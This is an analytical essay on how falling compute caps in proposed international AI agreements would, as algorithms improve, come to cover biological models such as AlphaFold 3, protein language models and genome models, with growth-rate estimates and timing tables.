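A cap on training compute is meant to keep general AI below some level of capability. As researchers find better algorithms, developers can reach that level with less compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast that is. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted this relationship:

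capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute required for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

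e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, 2.8 × 10^23 after two and 4.6 × 10^22 after three, which is about the amount used to train AlphaFold 3.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Their central estimates were fourfold and fivefold for the two older generations and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold. They also left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and so can gain more capability from a small training run. A cap might therefore have to fall faster than their estimate implies.

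Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

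Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26. Nesov roughly estimates that training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three. A cap of 10^26 might therefore still have stopped the strongest models of 2026, but it probably would not have done so for long.

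IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the reporting threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. AlphaFold 3 would still be far below 10^25.

Regulators also face pressure to raise reporting thresholds as the number of large models grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator with limited staff might prefer a threshold that rises with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five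 times a year. Training compute for biological models is growing more slowly, so the gap between AlphaFold and such a threshold would keep widening. A cap can't rise with the largest run, because its purpose is to stop the frontier from advancing.

MIRI expects its cap to weaken before it takes effect. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI imagines that governments would need one to two years to bring the agreement into force. It cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster rate. If the rate were sixfold, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years produce a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when MIRI chose the number. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to set the cap at 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is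 less than AlphaFold 3's training compute. MIRI left some room for such progress by choosing a low cap, and the draft lets the coalition change the figure later.

### How fast biological models are growing

The best growth figures come from Epoch AI. It kept only models that ranked in the top four by compute when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted a trend to each group, allowing the growth rate to change once. Growth slowed in May 2021 for language models and in May 2022 for specialised ones. Since those dates, training compute has grown by a factor of 3.7 a year for language models and 2.2 a year for specialised models such as AlphaFold.

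With so few models, the results depend on which ones Epoch AI includes.

| Models kept in each group | Language models, growth per year | Specialised models, growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest at the time | 4.0 (2.0–7.5) | 2.3 (1.3–4.4) |
| Top four | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.2 (1.1–7.4) |
| Top ten | 2.7 (0.7–8.3) | 4.3 (0.3–22) |

The interval for the top four specialised models runs from almost no growth to more than sevenfold growth a year. For the top ten, it also includes a steep decline. The slowdown is uncertain too. A trend with one change of rate fitted the data better than a steady trend, but the steady trend sometimes fitted better when Epoch AI resampled the data. Epoch AI says its coverage is thin, especially before 2020, but thinks it probably did not miss any model far above the trend.

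Epoch AI reported a much higher figure in its January 2024 survey, eight- to tenfold a year, because it averaged over the previous six years, which included the rapid growth before the slowdown. Villalobos and Atanasov, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards.

The best-known models roughly fit the slower rates. AlphaFold 3 came three years after AlphaFold 2 and took about 14 times as much compute to train, an increase of 2.4 times a year. Evo 2 came about three years after the largest ESM-2 and took 25 times as much, an increase of 2.9 times a year.

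Growth since then looks slower still. Had training compute grown 3.7 times a year, a successor to Evo 2 would have passed 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2026, but no known biological model has done so. Structure predictors growing 2.2 times a year would have gone from 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 2024 to about 1.9 × 10^23 in 2026. OpenFold3-preview2 used at most 9 × 10^22 FLOP by the cautious estimate. ESMFold2 exceeded the trend, with at least 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but only if the total includes its language model. Drug companies may have trained larger models privately.

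### When the cap would reach AlphaFold 3

If the cap falls and structure predictors grow at steady rates, the time until they meet is:

years = ln(cap ÷ training compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the cap × yearly growth in compute)

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is 25 times the training compute of a structure predictor trained with 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the cap falls sixfold a year and structure predictors' training compute stays the same, the cap reaches that level ln(25) ÷ ln(6), or 1.8, years after governments begin to lower it. If training compute also grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, the two meet after ln(25) ÷ ln(13.2), or 1.25, years, at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

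| Yearly fall in the cap | Basis for the rate | Years if predictors stay at 4 × 10^22 | Years if they grow 2.2 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36-fold | Ho and colleagues' central rate, at twice the pace | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 9-fold | Their rate for the best algorithms | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | Their central rate | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 3-fold | The older rate that MIRI cites | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
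| None | A fully effective ban on algorithm research | Never | 4.1 |

If the cap falls quickly, the growth rate of biology models' training compute has little effect on how long the gap lasts. With the cap falling sixfold a year, the gap closes in ten months to 1.7 years across Epoch AI's interval for the growth of specialised models. If the cap stays fixed, only compute growth can close the gap, and the same interval gives 1.6 to 34 years.

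The slow rate of 1.7 comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute a network needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Matching AlexNet is a narrow task from an earlier period, so the rate is a poor guide to general AI today.

There is also evidence for a faster rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted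 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If algorithms also improved at twice their former pace, the yearly gain would rise from sixfold to 36-fold, and the cap would reach AlphaFold 3 in under a year.

All these rates may be too high for small training runs, because many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves at most a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies, and they say progress might be faster at 10^25 than at 10^21. If so, governments could lower the cap more slowly as it approached the range of structure predictors. If the cap fell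 sixfold a year down to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and threefold a year after that, it would reach AlphaFold 3's training compute in 2.4 years instead of 1.8.

Protein language models have less time before they reach the cap. ESM3 and Evo 2 are already above 10^24 FLOP. If the cap fell sixfold a year, it would drop below the training compute of xTrimoPGLM in less than four months and that of ESMC 6B in about ten, even if nobody built anything larger.

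The gap would last much longer under Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP. At the same rate of decline, the cap would fall to AlphaFold 3's training compute in 5.7 years, or meet that of newer structure predictors in 3.9 years if their compute grew 2.2-fold a year. Genome models would reach the falling cap sooner, in two years if their training compute grew 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level.

### What a ban on algorithm research would change

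*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines its cap with restrictions on research into AI algorithms. MIRI argues that training compute tracks capability more closely when algorithms don't change. If the restrictions worked perfectly, governments would not need to lower the cap to account for better algorithms, and structure predictors would reach it in about four years if their training compute grew 2.2 times a year.

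Some people would probably evade the restrictions, because an inspector can find a large cluster of chips much more easily than a small team with a new idea. MIRI expects verification to become harder if AI systems that can do AI research spread widely, and METR's findings suggest that such systems are already contributing a good deal at Anthropic.

A leak of forbidden algorithms would first affect MIRI's lower threshold, the one for monitoring. Inspectors would check the algorithms in any run above 10^22 FLOP, so a developer with a forbidden one would use it in a smaller run or on hidden chips. MIRI acknowledges that it is betting that 10^22 FLOP is too little for superintelligence, even with illicit algorithms. If the coalition lost confidence in that bet, it would have to lower the monitoring threshold, but perhaps not the cap.

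That threshold is only 3.3 times the training compute of AlphaFold 2. If it fell sixfold a year, it would reach that level in eight months. If it fell 1.7-fold a year, a rate that may be closer to what a partly effective ban would allow, it would take a little over two years. University groups that retrain AlphaFold 2 would then have to apply for approval, though they could still train it.

### Whether structure prediction needs more compute

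Laboratories increased the number of experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank by less than a tenth in 2025, and at that pace the archive will take about 12 years to double. In that time, training compute growing 2.2 times a year would increase about 13,000-fold. Developers could not make good use of that much compute on so little new data, so they would have to train larger models, use larger crops or add predicted structures to the training data.

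Developers have so far relied heavily on predicted structures for training. OpenFold's distillation set for OpenFold3 began with 37 times as many sequences as DeepMind's set for AlphaFold 2. More predictions expose a model to more kinds of protein, but they also pass on the mistakes of the model that made them, so they are a weak substitute for experiments on the kinds of molecule that current predictors get wrong.

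Epoch AI concluded in its 2026 survey that the availability and quality of data appear to limit progress in biological AI more than compute does. The archive of protein structures was the most widely used training source it found, used by 159 of the 1,009 models with information on their data. The conclusion is an informed judgement, not the result of an experiment that varied compute and data separately. It is still significant because Epoch AI usually puts compute at the centre of its analysis.

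Comparisons between published models suggest diminishing returns. Training the language model inside ESMFold took 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and ESMFold scored 0.865 on a standard test of structure prediction. ESM3 took 59 times as much compute and scored 0.895, which cut the remaining error by about a fifth. Another 59-fold increase would bring training compute to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. If that removed another fifth of the error, the score would reach about 0.92. This is a crude extrapolation from two models with different designs. xT-Fold's language model took 33 times the compute of ESMFold's, for a gain of five points on a different test.

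Returns also diminish within a single training run. OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its chip time. The last 10% of accuracy can matter a great deal to a chemist who needs to know exactly where a drug binds, so developers may still think it worth the extra compute.

Some recent results suggest that scale helps. ESMFold2, from 2026, relies on a language model, ESMC 6B, that took 13 times the compute of the one in ESMFold, and Biohub reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on several tests. Scale alone doesn't explain this result, because Biohub also changed the structure module and trained on more sequences. Nor did the result require the largest available language model, since ESMC 6B took less than a quarter of the compute of ESM3. In 2025, the Evo 2 team chose to train its genome model on 9.3 trillion bases, which suggests that it expected further gains from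 scale.

The best reason for structure predictors to grow is the size of the things biologists want to model. Many important complexes have thousands of amino acids, and larger crops made AlphaFold 3 more accurate. By the operation count used earlier for OpenFold3-preview2, a crop of 1,536 tokens, twice the length of AlphaFold 3's longest, would take about 1.8 × 10^15 operations in the Pairformer, six times as many as one of 768. Training on 40 million such crops, the number in the OpenFold3-preview2 run, and doubling the result to allow for the rest of the model gives:

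2 × 1.8 × 10^15 × 40 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Twenty times the operation count for OpenFold3-preview2 is still only one-seventh of a cap of 10^24 FLOP. But the cautious estimate from chip time is 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and 20 times that is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap. The true figure would probably be nearer the lower estimate, since larger crops keep chips busier, but a developer would have to persuade inspectors of that before the run began. With the cap falling sixfold a year, even the lower estimate would be over the limit after about 13 months.

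### Efficiency gains in structure predictors

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that structure predictors need. AlphaFold 3's simpler processing of the sequence alignment is one example. Boltz-2 may be another, since it roughly matches OpenFold3-preview2 on proteins with small molecules and perhaps used less than half the compute.

Some improvements would do little to keep a training run under a cap on operations. ScaleFold, for example, reduced training time far more than it reduced the number of operations.

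No published estimate gives a yearly rate of improvement for structure predictors. Image recognition may be a fairer comparison than chatbots, since it is also a narrow task with a fixed goal. If the compute required for AlphaFold 3's accuracy fell 1.7 times a year, as Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet's, a cap that fell sixfold a year would reach that requirement in 2.6 years, compared with 1.8 if the requirement stayed constant. A cap that fell threefold a year would take 5.7 years instead of 2.9. The cap would reach the requirement in both cases because general AI would be improving faster than structure prediction.

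These figures assume that developers only want to match AlphaFold 3. So far they have used efficiency gains to build more accurate models, and total compute has gone up. A cap would force them to use the gains for smaller runs instead. MIRI's list of approved techniques could delay this for runs above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but below it developers could use any technique that the research restrictions allowed. If efficiency improved 1.7 times a year, a model as accurate as AlphaFold 3 would fit under that threshold in about 2.6 years, unless the coalition lowered the threshold first.
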